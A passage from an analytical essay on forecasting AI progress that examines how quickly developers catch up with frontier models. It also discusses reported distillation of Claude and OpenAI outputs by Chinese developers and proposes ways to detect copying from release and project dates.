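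A later study, *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, separated the effects of large firms from those of links between firms. It found that the links were about twice as important in turning shocks to individual firms into fluctuations in the total. Those links are purchases rather than imitation, so the comparison with AI is loose, but it suggests that forecasters should pay attention to how quickly a method spreads as well as who has it first.

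Information about one developer can therefore be useful for forecasting the industry, even to someone who doesn't care which company leads. A forecaster who extended the non-reasoning line from September 2024 to the end of March 2025 would have been about 8.5 points too low. If she had known about OpenAI's work in advance, she would have had reason to expect that the line would soon become a poor guide. She would also have needed to judge whether other developers would adopt the same method, because a method confined to OpenAI would have raised the frontier without raising the forecast for Google or Anthropic.

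Gabaix found something similar for US output. Oil shocks, monetary policy and interest rates from the previous two years accounted for 19% of the variation in growth, after a correction for the number of predictors. Adding the large firms' own past movements raised this to 34%. He fitted and tested the relationship on the same years, 1952 to 2008, so the gain on new data could be smaller.

### How quickly competitors catch up

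Competitors passed the first 12 of the 13 records on the reasoning line within the period of Epoch AI's data. They took a median of a little over three months, compared with about seven weeks for a single model's lead. Small differences in scores also affect these times. OpenAI's o3 stayed ahead of all competitors' models for seven months, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in less than three.

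Copying is plausible only when the gap between releases is long enough for a company to study a competitor's model, adopt its methods and train a new flagship. OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days, and GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro after 23, which is too little time for any company to do that work. OpenAI must already have been far along with both models, although it may have brought the releases forward.

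Developers that publish their models' weights have not been catching up with the frontier at a steady pace. DeepSeek's R1 scored about two months behind Epoch's frontier line when it was released in January 2025. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, was about six months behind the line with Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, seven with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and five with Kimi K3 in July. Each figure is uncertain by a month or two. These models can also speed up other developers, who are free to examine the weights and build on them.

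American companies have accused several Chinese developers of copying their models directly. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools.

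Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in making the copying look important. It attributes the accounts to them with high confidence, based on technical traces and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. However, its post does not include the underlying records or estimate how much the copied answers improved any company's model.

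The public scores don't show an obvious benefit for MiniMax, the heaviest user of Claude's answers. MiniMax-M2.5, released in February 2026, was 10.6 points below Epoch's frontier line, and MiniMax-M3 was 13.9 points below it in June. MiniMax might have fallen further behind without Claude's answers, and its gains may have been in coding and tool use, which make up only part of the ECI. Still, collecting millions of answers from a competitor's model is not enough reason to assume that a company will soon match that model.

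### Dates that could reveal copying

Release dates alone can't settle whether one company copied another, because they don't show when the work began. More useful evidence would be the dates when each company first tried a method, committed a large amount of compute to it and got its first good result. If Google's records showed a full reasoning project under way in the summer of 2024, OpenAI's release could not have started it. If the project began in October, copying would be much more likely. Companies could publish such dates after a year or two, when competitors would have little use for them.

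Researchers need dates more precise than the delay they want to detect. If copying takes six months, monthly records could show it, but yearly averages would mix the original gain with the copies, as in the five-developer example. Gabaix wished for similar data on ordinary firms. If economists knew exactly when a strike began or a product launched, they could track how the effects spread to the rest of the economy and more reliably separate that firm's shock from a common one.

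Even if precise dates show that one company moves first, it may only be responding faster than the others to the same cause. Researchers can best test this when a single developer is delayed for several months by something unrelated to its competitors, such as a fire at a data centre. If the competitors' next gains also come late, they probably depended on the delayed company. The safety pauses of August 2026 are a poor test, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused and the pauses lasted only weeks.

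Another useful comparison is between public models and those a company announces but keeps from the public, such as Claude Mythos Preview, whose answers competitors couldn't freely collect. If advances in restricted models reach competitors more slowly than advances in public ones, access to the models probably matters. If they spread equally fast, competitors are more likely to be learning from papers and former employees, or working on the same ideas independently. Companies tend to restrict the models that are hardest to match, which could also explain a delay, so a fair comparison would need many models.

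The most direct evidence so far comes from Anthropic's access logs. Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting Claude's answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. A common cause could hardly explain such a quick switch, so in this case one developer's release changed what another did. To find out how many points MiniMax gained from Claude's answers, someone would have to train the same model with and without them.
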